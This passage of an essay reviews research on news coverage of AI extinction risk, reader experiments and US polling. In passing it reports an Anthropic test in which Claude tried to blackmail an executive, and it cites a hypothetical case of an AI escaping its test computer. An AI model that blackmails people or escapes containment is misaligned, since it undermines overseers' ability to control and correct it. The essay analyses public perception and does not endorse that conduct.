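| Legal and rights problems, including privacy (13.6%) and discrimination (13.0%) | 32.9% |
| Effects on people's minds, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential risk | 7.2% |
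| Environmental damage | 1.9% |

An article can count in several rows. About one in 14 of the articles that described any harm mentioned existential risk, while economic harm was about three and a half times as common. Existential risk appeared in about one in 36 of all the AI articles in the collection. Extinction alone must be rarer, because the category also includes wars that break out after people lose control of AI. An article counts even if it mentions the risk only once, near the end.

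These percentages are approximate. Two researchers labelled 1,060 harms by hand and found that GPT-4o had put about 15% of them into a plainly wrong category. Allaham and colleagues reported only the categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70% of the cases. Because GPT-4o could miss some cases and wrongly include others, the true share for existential risk could be somewhat above or below 7%, but the error would have to be enormous for existential risk to be a leading theme.

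Both teams also mostly missed paywalled articles, and Ryazanov and colleagues acknowledge that paywalled outlets such as the New York Times may influence high-level debate at least as much as the popular free sites do.

A small share can still mean a lot of articles. Suppose 3% of AI articles mention extinction. If the number of AI articles rises from 100 a week to 1,000 and the share stays the same, the number that mention extinction rises from three a week to 30. Someone who counts articles could then say the news is full of AI doom, even though it is still a tiny part of AI coverage.

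### Countries and political leanings

In the 27-country collection, existential risk appeared in 9.0% of the European and Middle Eastern articles that described harm, compared with 6.7% in North America. Africa had the lowest share. Worldwide, right-leaning outlets mentioned it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8%). The figure for right-leaning outlets in Oceania was 23.1%, but they supplied very few of the region's articles, so a handful of stories could explain it.

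Broad categories can make extinction look more common in the news than it is. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covered six countries over the same period but used a different list of risks. In the United States, 20.0% of the articles that described harm fell under "AI system safety, failures, and limitations." That category covers more than extinction, which is what many readers would take "AI safety" to mean. Within it, left-leaning American outlets mostly discussed unreliable products, such as a ChatGPT whose guardrails users could easily break, while right-leaning outlets focused on AI that might annihilate humankind or escape human control. The paper gives examples of this difference but doesn't count how often each theme appears.

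Even right-leaning American outlets wrote more about other dangers than about extinction. Their most common theme was misuse of AI, which appeared in 43.1% of their articles about harm and included fears that the government would use AI to push a leftist agenda.

News about AI can also be gloomy without being about extinction. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) covers 8,924 articles about AI from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Piper and Pearman used two AI models to write down the moral of each story, and found that North American stories had cautionary morals more often than stories from the other regions. The words that distinguished the morals of North American stories included "greed," "exploitation" and "bias."

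But North American outlets were even more negative about other subjects. Piper and Pearman estimated that an AI article there had a 33.1% chance of being negative, compared with 40.8% for an article on another subject. In the other three regions, the chance for an AI article was between 12.8% and 14.7%. After they adjusted for how negative each article was, the gap between North America and the other regions in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0. Most of the gap may therefore reflect how negatively North American outlets report the news in general, rather than a particular fear of AI. This would also help explain why North American outlets were the most cautionary in one study but mentioned existential risk less than Middle Eastern outlets in another, although the two teams used different articles and measured different things.

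### What the counts leave out

None of these studies counts asteroid comparisons, so there is no figure for how common they are. The examples from 2023 onwards show that journalists used the comparison, but it could have been memorable and still rare.

The totals also mix news with opinion, even though a columnist who predicts extinction is making an argument and a reporter is usually passing on someone else's. Tegmark's essay and the *Business Today* report on it would each count as one article.

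Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, describe a study in which Sanguinetti and Palomo used an index of AI anxiety to compare newspaper headlines from before and after ChatGPT, and found the later ones more negative. Roe and Perkins examined only the headlines of 671 British news items in early 2023 and found no strong political split. Neither result shows what share of headlines were about extinction, since people can be anxious about AI for many other reasons. The larger studies didn't code pictures, so a calmly worded article with a picture of a killer robot at the top would still count as calm.

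Some researchers do treat existential risk as its own category of AI news, without showing how much of the coverage it accounts for. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) mentions a study that proposes four narratives in AI news: existential risk, immediate risks to society, a balance of risks, and effective accelerationism, which favours developing AI as fast as possible.

The most serious gap is that both collections of articles end in 2024. Allaham and colleagues' ends in October and Piper and Pearman's in September, though Piper and Pearman's paper came out in October 2026. Neither collection includes reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* or coverage of the break-in at Hugging Face or Coxon's resignation. By the autumn of 2026, extinction may have taken up a far larger share of AI news than these counts show.

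### The complaint that the media lost interest

Some campaigners thought extinction got too little coverage. Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the risk had seemed to enter mainstream debate after ChatGPT but had since "mostly dropped out of major media conversations." The post dates from around early 2025, since it describes two events of that January as recent: the excitement over the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the announcement of Stargate, a plan for huge American data centres. Wilson thought both had serious implications for catastrophic risk but had led to little coverage of safety.

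Wilson's other example is the fight over OpenAI's leadership, which journalists covered as a corporate drama. That fairly describes much of the reporting, but the fight took place in November 2023, only six months after the extinction statement. If the media had already lost interest by then, their attention lasted a very short time.

The post doesn't include a count, and the large studies can't test its complaint because they give one average for nearly three years. A share of 7% could reflect a burst of interest in 2023 followed by neglect, or a low, steady level throughout. Testing the complaint would require monthly figures for both the number of articles and their share. The complaint soon went out of date, as the New York Times covered *AI 2027* that April and several major publications had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book by the autumn.

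### Who supplies the warnings?

Reporters can't observe a superintelligence, so a story about extinction nearly always depends on somebody's statement. Brauner and colleagues cite Neri and Cozman's argument that experts' public statements can raise awareness of existential risk even when few actual incidents support it. The incidents of 2026 gave reporters more events to cover, but they still needed an expert to connect one of them, a break-in at a software company, to human extinction.

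| Who gives the warning | Example | What makes it news | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Hinton and Bengio | Fame and authority | Reputation and research funding |
| Company leaders | Amodei of Anthropic | A manufacturer is calling its own industry dangerous | Sales, and rules that suit large companies |
| Campaign groups | The Future of Life Institute and its pause letter | A clear demand with famous signatures | Donations and influence |
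| Former employees | Coxon, who left Anthropic | Conflict with an employer, and inside knowledge | In some cases, a new organisation to promote |

For a long time, journalists relied on very few experts. *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (Brennen, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) studied which academics appear in AI news. According to a summary by Ryazanov and colleagues, the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space in both the United States and Britain, and experts from industry had an advantage over those at universities. Only 6% of the experts were women. A few reporters also wrote a disproportionate number of the articles. Cade Metz wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in a collection from four outlets over 11 years.

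Because reporters quote so few people, coverage can change a lot when one of them changes his mind. If one of the ten most quoted scientists becomes frightened of AI, readers will hear about it repeatedly, even if the thousands of researchers nobody quotes haven't changed their views.

Money and time are part of the explanation. The Reuters Institute study appeared after media companies had cut specialist reporting, including science and technology journalism. A general reporter can confirm in minutes that a famous scientist said something, but might need weeks to judge whether it is true. A resignation or an open letter also comes with a date, a quotation and an opponent to call for comment. Testing AI models is slow and offers few of these advantages. Allaham and colleagues suggest that shared ideas about what is newsworthy, along with the technology industry's influence, may explain why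 coverage is so similar across regions. Their explanation is speculative because they counted published articles and didn't study how editors chose them.

The story is also an old one, so reporters don't have to explain much to audiences who already know the plot. *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) compares predictions of AI doom with Jewish and Christian accounts of the end of the world. In both, a flawed world receives a prophecy and goes through a time of suffering. Humanity's survival is then in doubt until a rescue brings paradise. Thelot's examples of these stages include an approaching asteroid and scientists who work out how to divert it at the last second.

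Thelot goes further and argues that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient fears. That doesn't follow from their resemblance to older stories about the apocalypse. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse, which is a good reason to demand evidence from anyone who adds another. But astronomers who discovered a real asteroid would be right to report it, even though the discovery would fit the same plot.

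### Is doom a form of advertising?

A more cynical explanation is that talk of extinction helps sell AI. A company that says its product might end the world is also saying the product is extraordinarily powerful, which investors want to hear. Becker made a similar accusation in his Atlantic review, and Huang questioned the companies' sincerity.

Critics also say that the warnings favour large companies by encouraging expensive rules. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $50 million a year. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.25% of it on complying, while a start-up with revenue of $50 million would spend all of it. The large company might support the law partly because it would remove a competitor.

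The best evidence for the charge is that the press has passed on the industry's claims before. Brennen and Nielsen found journalists doing so in 2018, when the people who ran AI companies were already among their main sources. If reporters let executives exaggerate what AI could do for cancer patients or coffee delivery, they might let them exaggerate its dangers too. But the same study also gives reason to doubt the charge, because companies were getting plenty of free publicity for their products without warning of extinction. It isn't obvious why they would need a message that also invites regulation and frightens their own staff.

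The charge that the warnings are marketing also doesn't fit most of the people who give them. Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek published theirs in 2014, more than eight years before ChatGPT, and none of them ran a company that sold a chatbot. Yudkowsky's call for a halt is unlikely to be an attempt to promote superintelligence. Coxon's warning attacked the company he had just left. Such people can have other interests. Wilson, for example, plans to seek funding for larger studies of how to persuade the public. But a campaigner who needs donations has a different motive from a company that needs customers.

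The charge is harder to dismiss when it is made against company leaders, and their actions are better evidence than their statements. Some AI companies have backed up their warnings by pausing part of their work. A pause can be good publicity, since a model too dangerous to release sounds impressive, but it also delays income and gives rivals time to catch up. A company therefore gives up much more by pausing than by warning of extinction in an interview.

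## What do warnings do to the people who read or watch them?

Extinction may take up only a small part of AI news, but a single article could change a reader's mind. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to make the public aware of such dangers, tested this with real articles and videos in December 2022 and April 2023. It recruited people through Prolific, a website where researchers find survey participants, and asked them the same questions before and after they saw one article or video.

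The Observatory twice asked participants to list three events that could cause human extinction in the next hundred years, starting with the most likely. It also asked for the percentage chance that AI would do so. It counted people as more aware if AI appeared only on their second list, or ranked higher there than on their first. In April 2023, it also asked them to rate their concern about AI from 0 to 10.

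In the first round, 500 Americans and Dutch people took part in groups of 50. The items they read or watched included a video of Elon Musk's warnings, a CNN report on Stephen Hawking and a 500-word explanation in Vox. The share of a group that became more aware ranged from 26% to 64%, depending on the item. The average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

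The second round had seven newer items and 350 Americans, again with 50 people per item.

| Item | Became more aware | Rise in average estimate of extinction | Rise in average concern (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist on how to stop AI going rogue | 52% | About 8 points | 1.5 |
| CNN: Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | 48% | 9 points | 1.5 |
| CNBC: Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 48% | 9 points | 1.3 |
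| *TIME*: Eliezer Yudkowsky on shutting AI down | 48% | 11 points | 1.3 |
| *TIME*: Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | Between 30% and 48% | About 4 points | 1.3 |
| Fox News article on Geoffrey Hinton's warning | About 30% | About 4 points | 0.9 |
| Fox News video of the White House responding to concerns | About 30% | About 8 points | 0.7 |

Every item moved people in the same direction on every measure, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. The differences between items are much less certain. One person is 2% of a group of 50, so The Economist's lead over the next-highest items on awareness was two people.

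The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets have more effect. More than 80% of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN or *TIME*, compared with 55% and 62% in the two Fox News groups. But the items also differ in content, from a White House spokesperson answering a question to an expert arguing that AI could kill everyone. To isolate the effect of trust, researchers would have to show people the same article under different mastheads. Participants' estimates of the likelihood of extinction don't fit the explanation well, since the Fox News video raised them about as much as The Economist did. The *TIME* article by Barten, who runs the Observatory, raised them no more than the Fox News article did.

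Averages can also hide how few people changed their estimates. If five people in a group of 50 raise their estimate from 10% to 90% and the other 45 keep theirs the same, the group's average rises by eight points. The Observatory noticed signs of this in the CNN and Fox News groups, where the median rose much less than the average.

### What a control group would have shown

Neither round had a control group of people who answered the same questions without seeing a warning, so we can't tell how much of the change came from the item and how much from taking the survey.

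The survey itself could easily have made participants more aware of AI risk, whatever the article said. Few put AI on their first list, but before writing their second, all of them had to estimate the chance that AI would cause extinction. If 24 out of 50 people became more aware after watching the CNN item, but 15 out of 50 would have done so after reading about gardening, the item would account for only nine people, or 18% of the group instead of 48%.

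The other difficulty is the demand effect, in which participants give the answer they think the researchers want. Participants list the most likely causes of extinction, read an article about AI wiping out humanity, and then make the list again. They can easily guess which answer the researchers are hoping for. Some will give it to be helpful, or to avoid looking as if they hadn't read the article. A control group doesn't completely fix this problem, because people who read about gardening can't guess that they are supposed to worry about AI. It would be better to ask the questions a few weeks later in a survey that seems unrelated to the article.

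The effect is probably strongest when researchers ask people how they have changed. In Wilson's pilot, participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks from AI, and 79% then said they were more concerned, including 21% who were "much more concerned." To answer, participants had to remember how concerned they were before seeing the material and compare. Some may also have said they were more concerned out of politeness.

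Wilson and the Observatory both campaign on the issue, so they had reason to hope for large effects, though that doesn't make their figures wrong. The Observatory published its weak results along with its strong ones, and acknowledged that it measured only short-term changes in what people said about themselves. But its figures are best read as an upper limit on the effect one news item might have in a few minutes.

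### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the audience's opinions before and after the event.

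They adapted AI Impacts' question about the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, and told people to assume that companies would carry on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Of about 180 people in the room, 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the average, calculated from the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) gave the same answer twice, while 29 went up and six went down.

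People who knew less about the subject beforehand moved more.

| How much they had heard before | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The remaining participant had heard nothing at all.)

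One explanation is that people who knew the arguments had already taken them into account, though you might then expect them to have arrived more worried than the newcomers, and Kestin and Soares found no significant difference between the groups' first answers. The newcomers may have been unusual, since most people who have never heard of a danger don't attend an evening talk about it. The 20% of experts whose concern fell were two people, far too few to show that the talk reassured experts.

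The Harvard audience was also far from typical. Before Soares spoke, 93% of the 89 people agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When a student association asked Harvard undergraduates about the same statement in 2024, about 40% agreed. The two years between the surveys may explain some of the gap, and only four of the 89 people were undergraduates, but a talk with "everyone dies" in the title mostly attracts people who already find the idea interesting or frightening.

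This study also had no control group, and the speaker was a co-author. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt social pressure to report a higher risk, though they answered anonymously. People who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident in them, which Kestin and Soares treat as a sign that their beliefs had really changed. This is weak evidence, because an hour with a confident, well-prepared speaker can make people feel sure of something they would doubt the next morning. The familiarity groups are also flawed, because people reported only after the event how much they had known beforehand. Someone whom Soares had just surprised might have decided that they had known little.

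### Do warnings distract people from present harms?

Many critics of extinction warnings worry that the public will listen and then stop caring about bias, misinformation and other harms AI already causes. According to this distraction argument, people have limited attention, and a story about the end of humanity is more exciting than one about a biased hiring program. People would therefore remember the first story and neglect the second, and companies would face less pressure to fix their products.

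*Nature*'s editors criticized extinction stories in 2023, calling them "fearmongering" and "not constructive," according to *Big Bang, Low Bar*. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made a similar criticism that year in *Scientific American*, adding that the warnings suit technology companies. A UK House of Lords committee said that exaggerated apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, though it didn't rule out catastrophe, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That paper criticizes both sides of the debate for neglecting people in poorer countries, where misinformation has already done damage.

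An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* suggested that superintelligence is very easy to talk about because Tegmark and Bostrom fill their books with wonderful stories about it. Being easy to talk about doesn't necessarily make it the greatest danger.

Experiments can test claims about what warnings do to people. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, with 10,800 participants in all. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited participants through Prolific and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

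Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. The first saw five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second saw five about harms AI causes now, the third saw five about its benefits, and the control group saw none. To keep differences in style from affecting the answers, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

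In the first experiment, the researchers then asked how likely people thought AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. They realised that this question mixed up how probable a problem was with how bad it would be, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. They used all three questions in the third experiment.

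The table shows how much higher or lower the people who saw extinction headlines scored than the control group.

| What people judged | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing an existential catastrophe (1 to 5) | **+0.28** (first) | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability of causing present harms (1 to 5) | **+0.18** (first) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (second) | +0.07 |
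| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | −0.42 (second) | +0.11 |

The figures in bold remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested. They had registered 69 in advance. Without the correction, three or four would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance, even if all 69 were false.

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. The effect was small, averaging about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the third experiment, Hoes and Gilardi also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31 points and no longer significant after the correction.

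Concern about present harms mostly stayed the same or rose a little. Only one result supports the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction expected present harms to have less impact, a drop of 0.42 that narrowly missed significance after the correction. The third experiment had more participants and found a small rise instead, so the drop may have been due to chance. The second experiment's sample or design may also have caused it, since half the participants were British and each person rated only one statement of each type.

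All four groups, even the one that had just read five headlines about the end of humanity, thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than an existential catastrophe, and that present harms were more likely. The University of Zurich, where Hoes and Gilardi work, summed this up by saying that we fear for our jobs more than for our survival. But participants thought the two kinds of danger would have about the same impact if they happened. Many people probably choose a number like 7 or 8 for anything that sounds serious, rather than believing that losing control of AI forever would matter about as much as biased software. If so, the question isn't a good measure of how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

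Demand effects could explain part of the 0.25 rise in concern about catastrophe, because participants who saw five extinction headlines could guess that the researchers wanted them to worry about extinction. Demand effects can't easily explain the main finding, that the headlines didn't distract participants from harms such as bias. Participants had no obvious reason to think they should keep worrying about those.

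A bigger weakness is that the control group read nothing, so the experiments can't fully separate the effect of extinction headlines from the effect of reading anything alarming about AI. The headlines were also fairly sober imitations of the New York Times, and a tabloid front page might have a larger effect. Even so, these are by far the largest and best-designed experiments on the subject. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who had made the distraction argument himself, publicly responded to the study by saying he had been wrong, although he had changed his mind more than a year earlier.

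### What the experiments can't show about distraction

A reader can rate two dangers 9 out of 10 each, but a newspaper editor with space for one AI story on the front page has to choose between them. So does a foundation with a fixed budget or a legislative committee with time for one hearing. Warnings about long-term risks could therefore distract institutions from present ones even if they don't distract readers. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which doesn't rule out that it sometimes does.

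Some critics were always more worried about institutions than about individual readers. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* discusses the work of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented social, political and environmental harms. Experiments that show headlines to people on Prolific can't test that claim.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* breaks the institutional argument into steps that people often skip. For example, critics who complain that extinction talk has put technology executives at the centre of the debate have to show that executives are more prominent, that extinction talk is the reason, and that their prominence takes attention away from present harms. The last step has some support, since executives who want to regulate themselves may well distract from such harms.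 But executives might instead be prominent because their companies make widely used products.

In August 2023, a few months after the public statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million over three years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. The foundation's 2021 grant to the group was $570,000 over five years. The increase is evidence against the idea that extinction talk immediately took money away from work on bias. But it doesn't show what the foundation would have given without the warnings, because there is no comparison case like the group in an experiment that doesn't see the headlines.

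### Does the wording matter, or only the subject?

Critics often object to the words journalists use for AI as well as the dangers they describe. If a reporter writes that a chatbot "thinks" or "decides," readers may imagine that it has a mind of its own and more readily believe it could turn against people. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording changes people's opinions.

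Hou and colleagues took published articles about large language models and about recommendation systems, the software that suggests what to watch or buy, and produced two versions of each with the same facts. One version stated that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do," while the other referred only to "the mechanisms behind them." Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages in one of the two versions. They also took a short comprehension test after each article, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine answers right. That left 815 people, all in the United States, who took part between January and May 2026.

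The wording made little or no difference. Hou and colleagues compared the two versions on 13 measures, including whether people would lose control of AI, whether it would replace doctors and teachers, and who was to blame when it did harm. With both technologies combined, the results on 12 of the 13 measures favoured the conclusion that human-like language had no meaningful effect, and the other was inconclusive. In most experiments that find no effect, researchers can't tell whether there was none to find or too little data to detect one. Hou and colleagues addressed this by using Bayes factors, which compare how strongly the results support an effect with how strongly they support no effect.

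Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a small effect could still build up over years of reading about machines that "think". A tiny shift could also matter if it affected millions of people. But the experiment makes it hard to argue that one article about a chatbot that "decides" things will noticeably alarm anyone.

Hou and colleagues gave 97 of the 815 people a separate "Doomsday" packet to check that their method could detect a change. It included extracts from an academic paper on catastrophic AI risks, a New York Times report on Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of a test in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an executive. After reading it, these people had a worse view of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The results for safety testing were about 37 times as likely if people's answers had really shifted as if they hadn't, and the results for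 society were more than 147,000 times as likely.

The evidence suggests that the packet had little or no effect on how much responsibility for harm people assigned to users and developers, or on how far they expected AI to replace human workers. The results were inconclusive for the AI's own responsibility and for loss of control, a main theme of the packet. People can apparently read several pages about AI escaping human control and decide that AI is bad for society without clearly changing their minds about whether it will escape.

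The safety-testing result, however, may reflect a change in the questions rather than the effect of the packet. To avoid repetition, Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, and gave everyone the two sets in the same order. If the second set invited more doubtful answers, the readers would seem to have lost faith in testing even if the packet had done nothing. Comparing them with the people who read the neutral articles would have addressed this, but the published test compares the Doomsday readers only with themselves. The result for society is more reliable because it comes from a single repeated question, although repeating a question makes it easier for participants to guess what the researchers want.

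### Nobody has tested the asteroid

There doesn't seem to be a published experiment on the asteroid comparison. Several of the Observatory's items were from the same spring as Tegmark's essay, but the essay wasn't one of them.

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, is the closest experiment to a test of the asteroid metaphor. It used a nationally representative online survey to compare people who read about AI as a "Pandora's box" with people who read about it as "social progress." Those who read about progress were more supportive of AI. Some participants also saw pictures, including menacing AIs from films, but these had an effect only in combination with the text. That is mildly reassuring about the pictures of killer robots that editors put above calm articles. Because the experiment compared a gloomy text with a hopeful one, it can't show what the Pandora's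 box metaphor added to the effect of the gloomy text.

A proper test of the asteroid comparison would keep the rest of the warning the same. Researchers could write a plain warning based on the story of Harrow, the invented company whose AI got out of its test computer for eleven minutes. One randomly assigned group would read only that warning. A second would read it with an added sentence comparing AI to an asteroid heading for Earth, and a third with a sentence comparing AI to an aircraft that its own maker thinks might crash. The researchers would then ask everyone how dangerous AI is, who is responsible and what should happen next.

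The question about responsibility might be the most interesting. If readers of the asteroid version were just as worried as the others but less inclined to blame Harrow, this would support the objection that the comparison hides the people building AI. If the answers were the same, writers could stop arguing about the comparison and concentrate on whether the warning is accurate. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that one sentence might have little effect. But the asteroid comparison implies that the danger is external and on its way, which is more than a word like "thinks" adds to a description of a chatbot.

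### Does a nearer date frighten people more?

Researchers have tested how dates in warnings affect readers, but for warnings about job losses, not extinction. In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in a wide range of jobs, from software engineering to nursing, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group wasn't given a date.

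*Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025) compared responses to three AI forecasts with different dates. According to its abstract, a nearer date generally didn't make people more concerned about losing jobs, and it didn't increase their support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. When Menon and Zhang combined the groups, reading a forecast did raise concern, but it still didn't change which policies people wanted.

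UC Merced's news page about the study, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is less clear. It reports in one place that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, and in another that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable. That makes sense, because a reader in March 2024 could look around a hospital and doubt that AI might replace nurses by 2026. But a significant result for 2060 alone doesn't show that it frightened people more than 2026 did. One forecast's effect can just reach significance while another's just misses, and the difference between them may still be due to chance.

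The finding counts against the assumption that "AGI by 2028" will alarm readers more than "AGI this century," and against the worry that imminent dates cause panic. But human extinction, unlike losing a job, is unfamiliar and irreversible. People might react to a near date for extinction with terror or with more disbelief, and the experiment can't show which. AI has also improved a great deal since March 2024, so a two-year forecast might seem more plausible to readers now.

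### How long does it last?

All of these researchers measured people's opinions within minutes or hours of the warning, and none reported surveying the same people again later. Hoes and Gilardi could have done so in their second and third experiments, but they excluded anyone who had already taken part. Excluding them was sensible, because people who remembered the first experiment might have guessed the purpose of the second, but it means nobody knows whether their readers were still more worried by the summer.

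Research on other subjects suggests that some of the effect might last. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press* cites a systematic review of studies that followed people over time, which concluded that the effects of news framing "persist beyond initial exposure." The Observatory's first study cited earlier research suggesting that about half of measured effects last. If that applied here, the 1.5-point rise in concern after the CNN item, on a scale of 0 to 10, would shrink to about 0.75 points, and some of that might have been politeness.

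People also don't usually encounter AI news through a single exposure. In autumn 2026, someone might have seen a headline about extinction one day, a scientist dismissing it the next, and an advertisement for a helpful chatbot on both days. Repeated warnings could strengthen each other, or people could get used to them. To find out, researchers would need to contact the same people again after a month or more, compare them with a control group, and record what else they had read about AI in the meantime.

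## How has public opinion moved, and did media coverage move it?

Nobody has followed individual readers for months after a warning, but pollsters have repeatedly surveyed Americans about AI since late 2022. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* notes that most of these surveys capture a single moment, and that comparable long-run data on opinions about AI are rare. To measure a trend, we need answers to the same question at different times. If one pollster gets 46% in 2023 and another gets 73% in 2026, the whole difference may come from what they asked.

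### Does AI come to mind?

The Existential Risk Observatory has asked Americans five times, in an open question, to name the three most likely causes of human extinction. It counts people as aware if they name AI, "robots" or "computers", but not if they only name "technology". Nobody mentions AI to them first, so the result measures unprompted awareness. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the full series, from surveys of 300 people recruited through Prolific. The margins in the last column are calculated from the sample sizes.

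| Survey | Named AI | Change in points | Margin of error on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | +5 | ±4.7 |
| April 2024 | 15% | +3 | ±5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | +9 | ±6.3 |
| August 2026 | 34% | +10 | ±7.2 |

Awareness probably rose by between 3 and 17 percentage points between December 2025 and August 2026. The measured rise was 10 points, from 24% to 34%, with a 95% margin of error of 7.2 points. The standard error of a percentage *p* in a random sample of *n* people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which for 300 people is about 2.5 points at 24% and 2.7 points at 34%. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 3.7 points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives the margin. If awareness hadn't changed, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

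The Observatory also claims in its headline that "the curve is steepening," though it calls this "somewhat more speculative" than the rise in awareness itself. Awareness rose by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by about 1.25 points a month after that. The difference of 0.8 points a month has a margin of error of about 1.1, so awareness could have been rising at a steady pace throughout.

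These margins cover only random sampling error. They don't account for differences between people who take paid surveys online and other Americans, and another poll suggests that such differences exist. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) gave 1,128 adult citizens a list of possible causes of extinction and let them choose up to three. Only 16% chose "robots / artificial intelligence," compared with the 24% who named AI without a list on Prolific four months later. Seeing AI on a list should make people more likely to name it, though the list also reminded them of other causes, such as pandemics and volcanoes. So 34% may well be too high for the US public as a whole.

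Otto, who wrote up the 24% result for the Observatory, called the method rough and said that some participants don't take every question seriously. If the same kinds of people answer carelessly each time, the trend is more reliable than any one percentage.

### Concern about the end of the human race

YouGov's question is different because it mentions AI. YouGov asks how concerned people are, "if at all," that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth." It first asked this on 3 April 2023, in a survey of 20,810 adults (YouGov, 2023).

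| Survey | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 43% |

The November figure comes from YouGov's survey of 1,989 adults, and the two 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% for the same wording in a survey of 1,110 adults in late November and early December 2024, which fits the dip.

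Concern fell after the spring of 2023 and then rose again. YouGov's article about the June 2025 survey correctly reported an increase since March, but the June figure of 43% was still slightly below the first result. A writer could accurately report either a rise or a fall, depending on where the comparison starts.

By September 2026, the share of people concerned about AI ending humanity was 17 points higher among liberals than among conservatives, a split that the national average doesn't show. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

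Reuters/Ipsos polls show less change. In May 2023, 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation, according to The Star's *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023). The pollster worded the question differently in August 2025, when Government Technology reported that 58% feared AI could risk the future of humankind and 20% disagreed. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) gives the sample for that poll as 4,446 adults. In a survey that ended on 5 October 2026, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk, according to CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. That was roughly the same share of voters as in August 2025, despite the break-in at Hugging Face and many warnings in September.

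The flat Reuters/Ipsos result is consistent with the Observatory's rising one, because someone who already agreed in 2025 that AI "could" endanger humankind has no stronger answer to give in 2026, even if the danger now comes to mind much more readily. Agenda-setting theory would predict this pattern.

### How the question changes the answer

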